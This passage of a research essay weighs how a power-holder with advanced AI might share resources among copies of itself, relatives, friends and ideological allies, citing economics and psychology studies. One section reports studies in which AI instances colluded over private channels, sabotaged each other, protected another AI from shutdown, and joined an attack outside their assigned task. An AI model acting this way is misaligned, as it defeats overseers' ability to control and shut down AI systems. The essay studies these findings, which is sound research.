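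Copies might still diverge. Replacing them frequently would prevent this, but it would also stop them from learning. A copy that forgot everything each evening could do a simple job like guarding a warehouse, but it could hardly govern a colony for a century. A governor that kept its memories might come to see the colony's interests differently from the government in the capital. The reset copies that Finnveden and colleagues propose could check the governor's decisions, but they would know less about the colony.

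Indexical preferences are a more serious problem, because they could set copies against each other as soon as they exist. Suppose a dictator wants to rule, and makes a copy to govern a distant province. The copy also wants to rule. It knows the dictator's secrets and remembers how he overthrew his predecessor. Making the copy more exact would make it more dangerous. Conflict between identical AI systems has already happened on a small scale. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) reports that Anthropic found that instances of its Claude models colluded almost immediately when they had a private channel, but sabotaged one another when they had conflicting objectives.

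Selfish copies might still cooperate if they expected to think alike. Imagine that two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Whatever the other does, defecting pays 1 more. But Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, analyse players who treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Let b be the probability that the other copy switches to defection if this one does. A copy that considers abandoning cooperation then expects

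b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

which is less than 2 whenever b is above one half. Exact copies, with b equal to 1, should always cooperate. This reasoning is controversial, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's, and many decision theorists would still defect.

It also does little to help a copy that depends on a power-holder. In the prisoner's dilemma both players face the same choice, but here the original has the galaxy and the copy has nothing, so the original can keep everything without expecting the copy to do anything comparable. The time to secure a fair division is before the copying, when the original doesn't yet know which of the two it will wake up as. An egoist who expected that they could wake up as either one might agree to split everything equally and have AI systems enforce the agreement.

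Caring about a copy as oneself would remove the conflict. *cooperation without kindness or strategy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that there is no prisoner's dilemma if a clone's interests are your own. Copies can form a superorganism only if they identify with each other in this way or share a cause, and being identical does not guarantee either.

If Shulman is right, copies could control enormous resources while receiving very little for themselves. The members of his superorganisms may exist for an hour and use only the electricity and hardware they run on. Aligned AI could also replace copies as stewards, just as it could replace most people, and it would be safer because it would not share the power-holder's ambition. A power-holder still unsure of its goals might prefer copies if it trusted only its own judgement.

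### Vanity

Rulers have often spent heavily on images of themselves. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until 2006, put up a gold-plated statue of himself that turned to face the sun. A ruler with better technology might prefer walking, talking copies to statues. If so, the ruler might always want more copies, as with the shrines in the earlier example of unlimited wants, and might spend everything left over after their own comfort on making and supporting them.

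But a vain person has reasons not to want copies. Unlike a statue, a copy could demand a share of the original's resources. Admiration is usually more flattering when it comes from someone else, and a person who is proud of being unique would no longer be unique after making a copy. Vanity might well lead a power-holder to forbid copies of itself and keep a large audience of other people, who would then receive at least some resources.

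People may also find duplicates unpleasant. *The Clone Devaluation Effect* (Yonemitsu, Sasaki et al., 2021) found that participants rated pictures of several people with the same face as eerier than pictures of people with different faces. The faces were not the participants' own, and someone might feel differently about a friendly copy who shared their memories. How people would treat their own duplicates is still largely unknown.

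### What AI systems do for other instances of themselves

AI systems are easier to study because researchers can run two instances of the same model together and observe how they interact. *Peer Preservation* (Potter et al., 2026), which Cassel and colleagues summarise, found that all eight models tested acted to protect another AI from being shut down. Cassel and colleagues also discuss a 2026 incident in which roughly 700 AI agents joined an attack that was outside their assigned task. Some risked their own scores to test techniques that would help the others. This resembles the self-sacrifice Shulman predicted, but the agents may have been acting on a general habit of helping or on behaviour that training had rewarded, and commentators still disagree about the cause.

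Early experiments found that models strongly preferred their own names. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave three popular models a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and asked them to write one of two AI names after each. On the public websites, the models made the choice that favoured their own name 87% to 98% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o through an interface that did not tell it which model it was, and returned when they told it its name. When they falsely told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini more than 99% of the time.

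Cassel and colleagues tested five models in seven workplace settings and measured how often each helped, comforted or protected another AI. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did more for models from their own family, while Grok 4.3 did less for other Groks. Averaged over the settings, the differences were at most 13 percentage points. In one setting, Claude shared resources with a coworker 51% of the time when the coworker was GPT-5.5 labeled "Opus 4.8", but 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labeled "GPT-5.5".

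So Claude favoured the label over the real copy. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise traces changes in cooperation to the family names that models can see in their instructions. An AI that cared about its copies would presumably want to check that they were copies, and a rival could exploit one that didn't. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) suggests that the favouritism most likely comes from human writing, in which people often trust insiders over outsiders. But it cannot establish whether training causes the bias or just fails to remove it without knowing how developers train models to treat other AIs.

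Favouritism does not appear in every task. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had three models from different companies grade about 450 transcripts on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.5 rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than others, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points respectively. After adjusting for how each judge used the scale, the paper estimated Claude's bias at 0.01 points.

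Results are less consistent in games where models divide points. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play 20 rounds in which each received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common pot. The pot grew by 60% and was split equally, so a player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and told others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round when told it was playing itself if both players were instructed to put the common good first, but about 3 points more if both were instructed to be selfish.

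Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models whom they were playing, and most of the differences shrank to less than a point. In a final study, four real instances of the same model played together. Knowing this led Claude Sonnet 4 to contribute up to 2.5 points more when it was instructed to favour the group, but made no significant difference when it was instructed to be selfish. An effect that a change of wording can reverse or remove is hard to describe as a stable preference for copies.

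Much of the cooperation between similar models also seems self-interested. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six switched from always defecting to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. The models' written reasoning was mostly about maximising their own payoff and hardly ever about the total for both players. Some cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses, which is no evidence of similar thinking.

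Za, Panos and Čuhel reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, based on more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with strangers whose choices matched their own as with other instances of themselves. An AI that reasoned this way would cooperate with its copies while it needed something from them, but it might have no reason to give them anything once it controlled everything.

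An AI's attitude to its copies could also depend on what it considers itself to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five open models to identify with their weights, their current running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training text described what "I" meant and contained no wishes or plans. Before training, fewer than 1% of answers called an identical deployment "me". After training, 70% did for models that identified with their weights, 83% for those that identified with their preferences, and none for those that identified with their current running process.

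Hao and Ho then asked whether the models would approve a complete copy of themselves that would bring no practical benefit. The untrained models approved 15% of the time. Models whose idea of themselves allowed for copies approved 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 24% for those that identified with a single process. The trained models also became more willing to approve copies of unrelated systems, so part of the increase was not specific to copies of themselves. The questions were hypothetical, and no model had to give up anything to make a copy. But if the pattern carried over to an AI with real power, a few sentences in its training about what it is could affect how much of the universe it filled with copies of itself.

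## Giving resources to family and friends

A power-holder with no interest in copies of itself may still want to give resources to the family and friends it loves. People already spend much of their money on those close to them, and rulers have often spent public money the same way. But even a sociable ruler is probably close to only a few hundred people, and they would struggle to use all the resources in a single galaxy.

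### Why people favour their relatives

The biologist William Hamilton published the standard evolutionary explanation in 1964. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes animals help their relatives can spread even when helping is costly. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the relative gains. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the two share a given gene through recent common ancestry. It is 0.5 for siblings and 0.125 for cousins, according to *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are*.

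Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that a relative can have three more. If the relative is a sibling, relatedness times benefit (rb) is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This is more than the one offspring given up, so selection favours helping. If the relative is a cousin, rb is only 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, so selection favours keeping the offspring. The cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for selection to favour helping.

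This explains why affection for relatives evolved, but it doesn't describe what people want. Most people never think about relatedness. They love the people they grew up with or live with, who for most of human history were usually kin. Parents love adopted children, and people often do as much for friends and spouses as for siblings. A man who aimed to spread his genes would want to fill the galaxies with his clones, for whom r is 1, but hardly anyone wants that. If his daughter became a brain emulation, she would have no genes, but he would presumably still love her. An AI system has no relatives in Hamilton's sense, so the explanation applies only to human power-holders.

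A reflective person could learn where their attachment to family comes from and still endorse it. Philosophers disagree about whether they should. In *Political Justice* (1793), William Godwin imagined a fire in which one could save only Archbishop Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands, or his chambermaid. He thought one should save the archbishop even if the chambermaid were one's mother. Nearly two centuries later, Bernard Williams argued that a man who saves his wife only after checking that morality permits it has had "one thought too many".

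Most people agree with Williams that it is right for a man to save his wife before a stranger. But the wife in his example is in danger, and a power-holder's wife would be safe. Someone who agrees with Williams doesn't have to think it right for a power-holder to give his wife a second galaxy before a stranger has enough to eat.

### How concern falls with distance

Psychologists have tried to measure how quickly generosity declines as people become less close. Jones and Rachlin, in *Social Discounting* (2006), asked how much money people would forgo so that someone else could have $75. The amount fell as the other person became more distant, and it followed a curve of the form

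v = V/(1 + kN)

where V is the value of the reward before any discount, v is what the giver would forgo, and N is the other person's place on a list that runs from 1, the closest person in the giver's life, to 100, a near or complete stranger. The constant k is larger for people whose generosity falls off faster.

If V is $75 and k is 0.05, which is within the range found in experiments with American students, the giver would forgo $50 for the tenth person on the list and $12.50 for the hundredth. Jones and Rachlin also tried an exponential curve, in which concern shrinks by the same proportion at each step, but it fitted less well, according to *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*. The table gives both curves for the same k.

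| Place on the list (N) | Amount forgone, V/(1 + kN) | Amount forgone, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71.43 | $71.34 |
| 10 | $50.00 | $45.49 |
| 20 | $37.50 | $27.59 |
| 100 | $12.50 | $0.51 |

The curves are nearly the same for close friends but differ by a factor of about 25 for the hundredth person. The difference would be much larger if someone were dividing galaxies among billions of people.

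Closeness only partly explains why people favor relatives. Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Altruism Among Relatives and Non-Relatives*, found that students would forgo significantly more money for a relative than for a non-relative to whom they felt equally close. Those sums were imaginary, but Liu, Derrington and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, used real money. They had 51 Chinese and 51 French students divide sums of around 100 yuan or euros, respectively, with people they knew, and paid out a tenth of one randomly chosen division. The Chinese students gave more to family members than the French students did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they gave to non-relatives at any social distance. If that pattern held for power-holders, culture might affect how much their relatives received without much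 affecting what friends or strangers received.

Generosity may not decline with social distance everywhere. Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, adapted the test for poor communities in Bangladesh and Indonesia where few people could read well. Social distance had no independent effect on generosity there, though it did among their American participants, and their checks suggested that problems with the method could not fully explain the difference. Individuals vary too. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* reports that people who had made extraordinary sacrifices for others valued the welfare of socially distant people more than usual, though few such altruists are likely to be among those who seize power.

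### What people did with $10,000

Most such experiments involve small or imaginary sums, but *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer et al., 2023) studied gifts of $10,000. A wealthy couple gave that amount to each of 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. On average, the recipients spent over $6,400 in ways that benefited others. Nearly $1,700 of this went to charity, and most of the rest benefited people directly rather than through an organisation.

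The researchers defined "benefiting others" broadly. In TED's *How much happiness can 2 million USD buy?* (2024), Elizabeth Dunn, the psychologist who led the research, said it included taking friends out for dinner, which the person paying also enjoys. Stenlund, Guo and colleagues later sorted the purchases by type in *How spending decisions shape happiness in everyday life*. They counted 1,067 gifts to individuals, averaging $529 each, or about $2,800 per participant. This category combines gifts to family, friends and strangers, including a family trip to Disney World, a phone for someone's mother and cash for a homeless person.

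Some people gave to all of these groups. Chris Anderson, head of TED, which ran the experiment, describes one of them in mindbodygreen's *The Infectious Generosity Phenomenon* (2024). Lydia Tarigan, a creative director in Indonesia, received 140 million rupiah and spent almost none of it directly on herself. She gave 10 million to each of two co-workers and 5 million to a colleague with cancer whom she knew less well. She also paid for health checks for her family and donated to flood victims, a wildlife charity and a pet rescue.

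Reputation does not seem to explain the generosity. The researchers asked half the participants to tell their Twitter followers what they bought and the other half to keep it private, and the two groups spent similar amounts on others. But the money was itself a gift, and several recipients told Anderson they would have spent lottery winnings differently. They also had to spend everything within three months, so they could not keep most of it invested as billionaires do.

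An experiment with lottery prizes suggests that people give a smaller fraction when more is at stake. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked people to commit part of a possible prize to charity before the draw. The fraction fell as the prize rose from €5 to €100 and €1,000. Nobody promised all of the €1,000 prize, but participants still promised roughly 20% of it. That is slightly more than the 17% Dwyer's participants gave to charity, though it is easier to promise part of a prize one will probably not win.

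Neither sum comes close to satisfying most families. Participants in the poorer countries earned about $10,000 a year, and many must have had relatives with unpaid bills. A power-holder could pay every relative's bills on the first day, so the experiment is better evidence that family and friends come early in most people's plans than that they would get two or three times as much as everyone else.

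### What rulers have done for their own people

Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, built a $100 million palace complex in Gbadolite, his remote ancestral home town. The town also had an airport that could handle Concorde and the country's best water, electricity and medical services. *Regional Favouritism* (Hodler and Raschky, 2014) cites Mobutu as an extreme case of the common practice of leaders favouring their home regions. The paper uses satellite measurements of night-time light, which tends to be brighter where there is more economic activity, to test whether a region became brighter when someone born there led the country. The data cover 38,427 regions in 126 countries from 1992 to 2009.

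On average, a leader's home region became about 4% brighter at night, which corresponds to about 1% more GDP. In countries with weak political institutions, brightness rose by around 30% and GDP by around 9%. Regions that are already booming might tend to produce leaders, so Hodler and Raschky also looked at the years just before a leader took office and just after one left. They concluded that the leaders caused the increases. The favouritism took a few years to begin and grew faster after about 12 years in power, but the benefit did not last after the leader left office. Düben, Hodler and Raschky (2026), in *Regional Favoritism*, found the same pattern with new data from many more countries and years.

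Leaders also favour their own ethnic groups. De Luca, Hodler and colleagues (2018), in *Ethnic Favoritism*, studied several thousand ethnic regions in around 140 countries from 1992 to 2013. Night-time light became 7% to 10% more intense in the homelands of leaders' ethnic groups, and the effect was not confined to Africa, poor countries or autocracies.

These effects are large for the leader's birth region but small for the country. The 126 countries averaged about 305 regions each. If a country's regions all had equal incomes, an extra 9% of income in one of them would add only 0.03% to national GDP. Leaders may have sent a good deal more to relatives in ways that produce no light, such as foreign bank accounts. Part of what reached the birth region went to many people the leader had never met, since Hodler and Raschky found that the benefits spread over fairly large areas.

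Lower officials do the same when they can. *One Mandarin benefits the whole clan* (Do, Nguyen and Tran, 2017) found that promotions of Vietnamese officials led to many kinds of new infrastructure in their ancestral home towns. This was true at every rank, even for officials with no authority over a budget, but not for elected legislators. The sample in an earlier version of the study was 603 ranking officials from 2000 to 2010.

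### Affection or payment

Past favouritism is a poor guide to what a ruler with advanced AI would do, because much of it may have been in exchange for support. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed the best-known theory of such exchanges in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call the people with some say in choosing the leader the selectorate, and the part of it whose support the leader needs the winning coalition. The winning coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy, but a few hundred generals, officials and party bosses in a dictatorship.

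The size of a leader's coalition affects what he buys. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend in a country of 10 million people. He can build roads that are worth $200 to every citizen, or he can divide the money among his coalition. If the coalition has 1,000 members, each would get $1 million, which they would much prefer to the roads. If it has 6 million members, each would get only $167, so the ruler would please them more by building the roads. The roads would also benefit the other 4 million citizens, whether or not he cared about them.

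A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also cheap to keep loyal. Suppose the ruler needs 1,000 supporters and could choose them from a million people. A general who helps a rival take power has no guarantee of a place in the rival's coalition. If the rival chose its members at random, the general's chance would be one in a thousand. He will therefore stay loyal for much less than an equal share of the budget. The ruler can spend what is left of the budget as he likes.

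Loyal AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials could reduce the winning coalition to almost nobody. The ruler could then spend the entire budget as he liked. Selectorate theory does not predict how he would spend it, since the theory is about what leaders must do to stay in power. A group he had paid only for its support would have no reason to expect further money, while people he loved might receive far more than before.

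It is hard to tell how much past favouritism came from each motive. Members of a leader's ethnic group often fill the army and the ruling party, so help for an ethnic homeland could easily be payment for their support. The Vietnamese evidence suggests affection more than payment. Do and colleagues report that the favours went to small communes with no political power and were larger where family values were strong. In an earlier paper from the same project, Nguyen, Do and Tran (2012) found that officials favoured their home commune and ignored the surrounding district, which could have offered them more political support. But some officials may have wanted their old neighbours' respect as much as their welfare, and a ruler with AI could secure praise without building anything.

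AI would also weaken the restraints that now limit favouritism. Hodler and Raschky found much less favouritism where institutions were strong, presumably because courts, voters and term limits hold leaders back. A ruler without these restraints could give as much as he liked to the people he cared about. So AI might reduce favouritism given as payment and increase favouritism given out of affection, and we cannot tell from existing studies which change would be larger.

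A ruler's relatives are not always rich or even safe. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had his 19 brothers strangled so none could claim the throne. Other rulers have given relatives high office because they trusted no one else. AI could make both practices unnecessary. A ruler with incorruptible AI guards would have less to fear from a brother and less need of him as a minister, and a ruler who never expected to die would need no heir. How much relatives received would then depend more on whether the ruler liked them.

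### How much a small circle could use

If the ruler did like them, making them all comfortable would cost almost nothing. Take the earlier actor whose own comfort had a value of ln(x) and who gained 0.000001 from each unit it spent on others in general. Now suppose it also has 300 relatives and friends, and that it cares half as much about the comfort of each as about its own. If one of them receives y units, this adds

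0.5 ln(y)

to the actor's utility. One more unit for that person is worth 0.5/y, which falls to 0.000001 when y reaches 500,000. All 300 together would therefore receive 150 million units, less than a millionth of a budget of 10^15. Even if they had very expensive tastes and took a whole galaxy between them, they would use only one in 4 billion. This is the argument from abundance applied to a group instead of one person.

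The result depends on the power-holder wanting something else that saturates more slowly. Suppose instead that it cares only about individual people's comfort, that each person's comfort grows with the logarithm of their resources, and that its concern for each person follows Jones and Rachlin's formula with k = 0.05. It would then divide resources among people in proportion to its concern for each. If it could rank all 8 billion people from closest to most distant, the closest 100 would get about 9% of everything. The first person on the list would receive nearly 10 million galaxies and the last about a fortieth of a galaxy.

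With the exponential curve and the same k, the closest 100 would get more than 99%. Jones and Rachlin's data fit the first curve better, but their list stopped at 100 people, and nobody has measured how concern declines over the next 8 billion. Most people probably don't distinguish between the millionth and the billionth person on such a list. If concern stopped falling after the hundredth person, strangers would get nearly everything because there are so many of them.

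A small circle of family and friends might also grow. If 300 people and their descendants increased by 1% a year, they would number about 6 million after 1,000 years. After roughly 4,200 years they would outnumber the stars in all 4 billion reachable galaxies, assuming 100 billion stars in each. They could not grow that fast for that long, because most of those stars are millions or billions of light years away. But if a power-holder promised a comfortable life to every future descendant, there would be no upper limit on the resources promised.

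The power-holder might not care much about such distant descendants. A great-great-grandchild has an r of only 0.0625, and after ten generations r is below 0.001 unless relatives have children together. The power-holder would also never meet most of them unless it lived for a very long time. But it might care about its children's wishes, and they would want their own children to do well, and so on down the generations. A ruler who wanted to found a dynasty might also value the family line itself, even without caring much about any particular member.

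If each of the 300 persuaded the power-holder to look after 300 more friends of their own, and those people did the same, the third round of requests would bring the total to about 8.1 billion people. In practice the circles would overlap heavily, since friends tend to know the same people, and requests might be less persuasive at each step. Still, keeping someone comfortable would take so few resources that even a weak wish to please a friend of a friend may be enough.

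The power-holder could also give its friends control of resources rather than a comfortable life. If it divided 4 billion galaxies equally among 300 friends, each would get about 13 million. None of them could use that much for personal comfort, so each would have to decide what to do with the rest. Some might build monuments, and others might support causes the power-holder had never cared about. If only three of the 300 divided their galaxies equally among 8 billion people, every 200 people would get one galaxy. But people tend to choose friends who resemble them, and a tyrant's 300 closest associates might not include three who would do this.

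## Giving resources to people with similar outlooks

Friends who each received millions of galaxies might spend them on things the power-holder disliked. The power-holder could instead give the galaxies to people who shared its religion, politics or moral views, including strangers. These people could also use far more resources than family and friends would, since a movement that wants as much worship or wilderness as possible could always use more galaxies.

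### Liking believers and trusting them

A power-holder might give resources to like-minded people because it wants them to live well, or because it trusts them to advance a shared cause. For example, a socialist ruler might give an old comrade a large house either as a beneficiary, to enjoy in retirement, or as a steward, to run as a party school. Only a steward would risk losing the house to an AI system that could run the school better.

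Psychologists draw a similar distinction when they study in-group favouritism, the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders. People might favour their group because they care more about its members' welfare, or because they expect its members to behave better. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015), a review of experiments with economic games, concluded that it was unclear how much each reason contributes.

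If a power-holder only wanted the universe to contain many minds sharing its beliefs, it could create digital minds with those beliefs and would not need existing believers. It would then give existing believers resources only if it cared about them as individuals or felt it owed them for their loyalty.

### When similar people want different things

People can have very similar outlooks and still want to use the same resources in conflicting ways. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay for Forethought, Annie and Bob both prize worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more in common with Bob, yet she would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

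Suppose each of them controls one galaxy, and a galaxy used exactly as its owner wishes is worth 1 to that owner. Annie and Bob see no value in each other's temples, so neither can do better than the 1 they get by keeping their own galaxy. But Annie and Claudia could fill both their galaxies with small religious communities that leave most of the land wild. If each thought such a galaxy 80% as good as her ideal one, the two galaxies together would be worth 1.6 to each of them.

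The deal would fail if Claudia wanted land with no people on it. Annie and Bob would still be allies against somebody who wanted to ban religion. Whether two people are natural partners depends on what they are deciding, and a shared enemy can hide a disagreement until the enemy is gone.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a similar conflict between idealists. Some want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. Their rivals want the same galaxies for something else, such as societies of human-like minds or a different kind of flourishing. They compete partly because they are alike in caring about distant galaxies and always wanting more of them. Someone who only wants a pleasant society in the Milky Way is much easier to satisfy, because an idealist with 4 billion galaxies could give that person the whole Milky Way and lose almost nothing.

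People sometimes compete hardest with their own group. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reports that participants in contests were nastier to members of their own group than to outsiders, although people also favour their own group when they can cooperate. In one of its studies, 400 people in Britain interacted with a compatriot and with people from 14 other countries. Compatriots may not share an outlook, so this is only indirect evidence about people like Annie and Bob.

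### Joining forces with compatriots

People who hold resources may all gain by jointly funding something each of them values a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) considers which group a nationalist would join. Suppose he values spending on his nation 100 times as much as spending on a consensus good. He can join a deal with 1 billion fellow nationalists to fund the nation, or one with all 10 billion people in the world to fund the consensus good. Everyone who joins a deal contributes one unit. The national deal is worth 100 × 1 billion = 100 billion to him and the universal deal is worth 1 × 10 billion = 10 billion, so he does ten times better with his fellow nationalists.

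With these values, a national deal is better only if the nation has more than 100 million people, which is 1% of those who could join the universal deal. Norway has fewer than 6 million, so a Norwegian nationalist would do better with a universal deal if at least 600 million people joined it. But nationalists in the largest countries would have little reason to join the universal deal.

Favouring compatriots is common. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) found that in nearly every country studied, people cooperated more with their own nation than with others. But that does not mean many people value their nation 100 times as much as the things everyone wants.

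*The value of moral diversity* gives a smaller example, which does not work as stated. Ten people from ten different nations each have one unit to spend. Each person values a unit at 1 if it pays for copies of himself, 0.8 if it pays for his nation's glory, and 0.11 if it pays for a consensus good. If all ten pay for the consensus good, each gets 10 × 0.11 = 1.1, slightly more than the 1 he would get from copies. Forethought then adds a second person from each nation and concludes that everyone would now prefer to fund national glory with his compatriot. The table shows what each person would actually get.

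| What the twenty people pay for | Value to each member of one pair | Value to each of the other eighteen |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays for copies of himself | 1 | 1 |
| Every pair pays for its own nation's glory | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Everyone pays for the consensus good | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| One pair pays for its nation's glory, the rest for the consensus good | 3.58 | 1.98 |

All twenty do better if they all fund the consensus good, which gives each of them 2.2, than if every pair funds its own nation. But a pair that leaves while the other eighteen keep contributing gets 1.6 from national glory plus 18 × 0.11 = 1.98 from the consensus good. It stays ahead of 2.2 only while at least six of the others contribute. Every pair has the same incentive to leave, and if they all do, everyone ends up with 1.6.

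Changing the three values would not make the example work. Giving everyone one compatriot doubles what a national deal is worth, but it also doubles the number of people contributing to the consensus good. Larger nations would make a difference, because with the original values a nation does better on its own if it contains more than about 14% of the people. If the twenty people came from four nations of five, national glory would be worth 5 × 0.8 = 4 to each of them, well above the 2.2 from the consensus good.

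These calculations apply only to people who have something to contribute. A sole power-holder with the same values would spend everything on copies of himself, because he values them most and his compatriots have nothing to offer him. In this model, a nation would gain nothing if one of its own citizens came to control the universe.

### How much people favour their own groups

Experiments suggest that most people favour members of their own groups, but only moderately. In *Moral Universalism*, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021) asked 6,591 Americans to split an imaginary $100 between a random stranger and a member of one of their own groups, such as someone who shared their political views, religion or values. On average, they gave about $62 to the member of their own group. This average also covers groups that have little to do with outlook, including neighbours and extended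 family.

The same people divided 100 "trust points" according to whom they trusted more, and again gave about 62 to their own group. Those who favoured their groups with money generally favoured them with trust too (the correlation was 0.82 after correcting for measurement error). Because people tend to like and trust the same groups, it is hard to tell whether liking or trust matters more.

The average is a poor guide to how any particular power-holder would behave, since one might treat everyone alike while another might care only about his church. Enke and colleagues found that differences between individuals explained 31% of the variation in these choices, differences between groups explained 8%, and particular people's attitudes to particular groups explained another 36%.

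We usually care less about people who share our religion than about our relatives. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide an imaginary $1,000 between two equally well-off recipients. Participants gave 22% more to a family member than to someone who shared their religious beliefs. Half of the decisions were equal splits. Men gave strangers less than women did, and older people gave them less than younger people did, by about 2% of the money in each case. These differences are too small to matter much, even though most rulers have been older men.

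Cappelen and colleagues also told some respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people. This made no significant difference, so respondents do not seem to have favoured their own groups because they thought those members deserved more. Affection or a sense of special duty would explain the result better. But the recipients did not have to do anything with the money, so the survey did not test whether people would choose a fellow believer as a steward.

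People favour their group less when they need nothing from it. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis of many experiments, found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations. The effect was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each person's payoff depends on what the others do. It was 0.19 in situations without that dependence, such as the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has no say. With an effect of 0.19, a person giving to their own group would be more generous than a person giving to outsiders in about 55% of random comparisons. A power-holder who depends on nobody is much like the player dividing the money, so 0.19 is probably the better guide. Cappelen and colleagues note that the meta-analysis found as much favouritism with imaginary money as with real money.

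Generous people may be no more even-handed than selfish ones. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found in-group favouritism in every country it covered. Participants who were generally concerned for others distinguished more sharply between their own group and outsiders than selfish participants did, though the pattern reversed in some countries. A kind ruler may therefore give away much more than a selfish one, but mostly to his own side.

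### Rewarding allies or punishing opponents

The meta-analysis concluded that people discriminate to help their own group, not to hurt others. Politics may be an exception. Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, ran three experiments with 1,842 Americans around the time of the 2024 presidential election. In one, a participant could keep $2.50 or send it to a second person. If the participant sent it, the second person decided whether the sender would get $3.75 or nothing. The second person got $2.50 either way, so choosing nothing hurt the sender without benefiting the second person.

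About 8% of participants gave nothing to a supporter of their own party, while 34% gave nothing to a supporter of the other party. Participants treated people of unknown politics about as well as allies. Many of those who gave an opponent nothing thought this was right. In another experiment by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, an exercise made participants like their opponents more but did not reduce discrimination against them.

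A power-holder who behaved like these participants would treat strangers almost as well as allies and leave out only its opponents. Including opponents would take so little of a vast budget that leaving them out would be purely a matter of hostility. *Tribalism in America*, based on games that 1,210 Americans played in May 2019, found that partisan behaviour had increased since the Obama years. If it can rise within a few years, a power-holder's hostility might also fade once it had no opponents left to fear.

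### How ideological regimes treated believers

Movements that have won power have disagreed about what they owe their believers. According to Muslim tradition, the first caliph, Abu Bakr, shared revenue equally among Muslims because he thought God would reward their faith. His successor Umar, who ruled from 634 to 644, paid more to those who had joined earlier. Veterans of the battle of Badr, who had fought for Islam when it was weak, received about 5,000 dirhams a year, while many latecomers received a few hundred. The stipends were partly military pay, since Umar still needed an army.

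The early Soviet Union treated its believers more like stewards. Until the early 1930s, a rule called the party maximum limited the pay of Communist Party members, so a communist factory director could earn less than the engineers who worked for him. But senior officials had special rations, housing and clinics, and their privileges grew after Stalin dropped the limit.

Sharing Stalin's ideology did not keep people safe from him. Nikita Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members elected to the party's Central Committee in 1934. Few people had professed beliefs closer to Stalin's, but some of these members were prominent enough to replace him. Two communists who each want to lead the party are in conflict even if they agree about everything else, just as two egoists are in conflict if each wants the same galaxy.

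Regimes also find it hard to tell who really agrees with them. North Korea has long sorted its citizens by presumed loyalty, which affects where they can live, study and work. But it judges their loyalty largely by what their fathers and grandfathers did around the time of the Korean War. In the Soviet Union, party membership helped people's careers, so even people who didn't believe in communism had a reason to join. The party had about 19 million members in 1989, yet few tried to defend it when Boris Yeltsin banned it in Russia two years later.

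Believers received part of what they got in exchange for their support, as did home regions and ethnic groups. A ruler with loyal AI would not need that support and would have less to fear from rivals. Such a ruler might treat believers much better than Stalin did, or might forget about them, and we cannot tell which from these cases.

### Whether agreement would last

Even sincere allies might stop agreeing after thinking for thousands of years with the help of superintelligent AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be near each other after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, the gap is 17 centimetres after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles after 100 miles.

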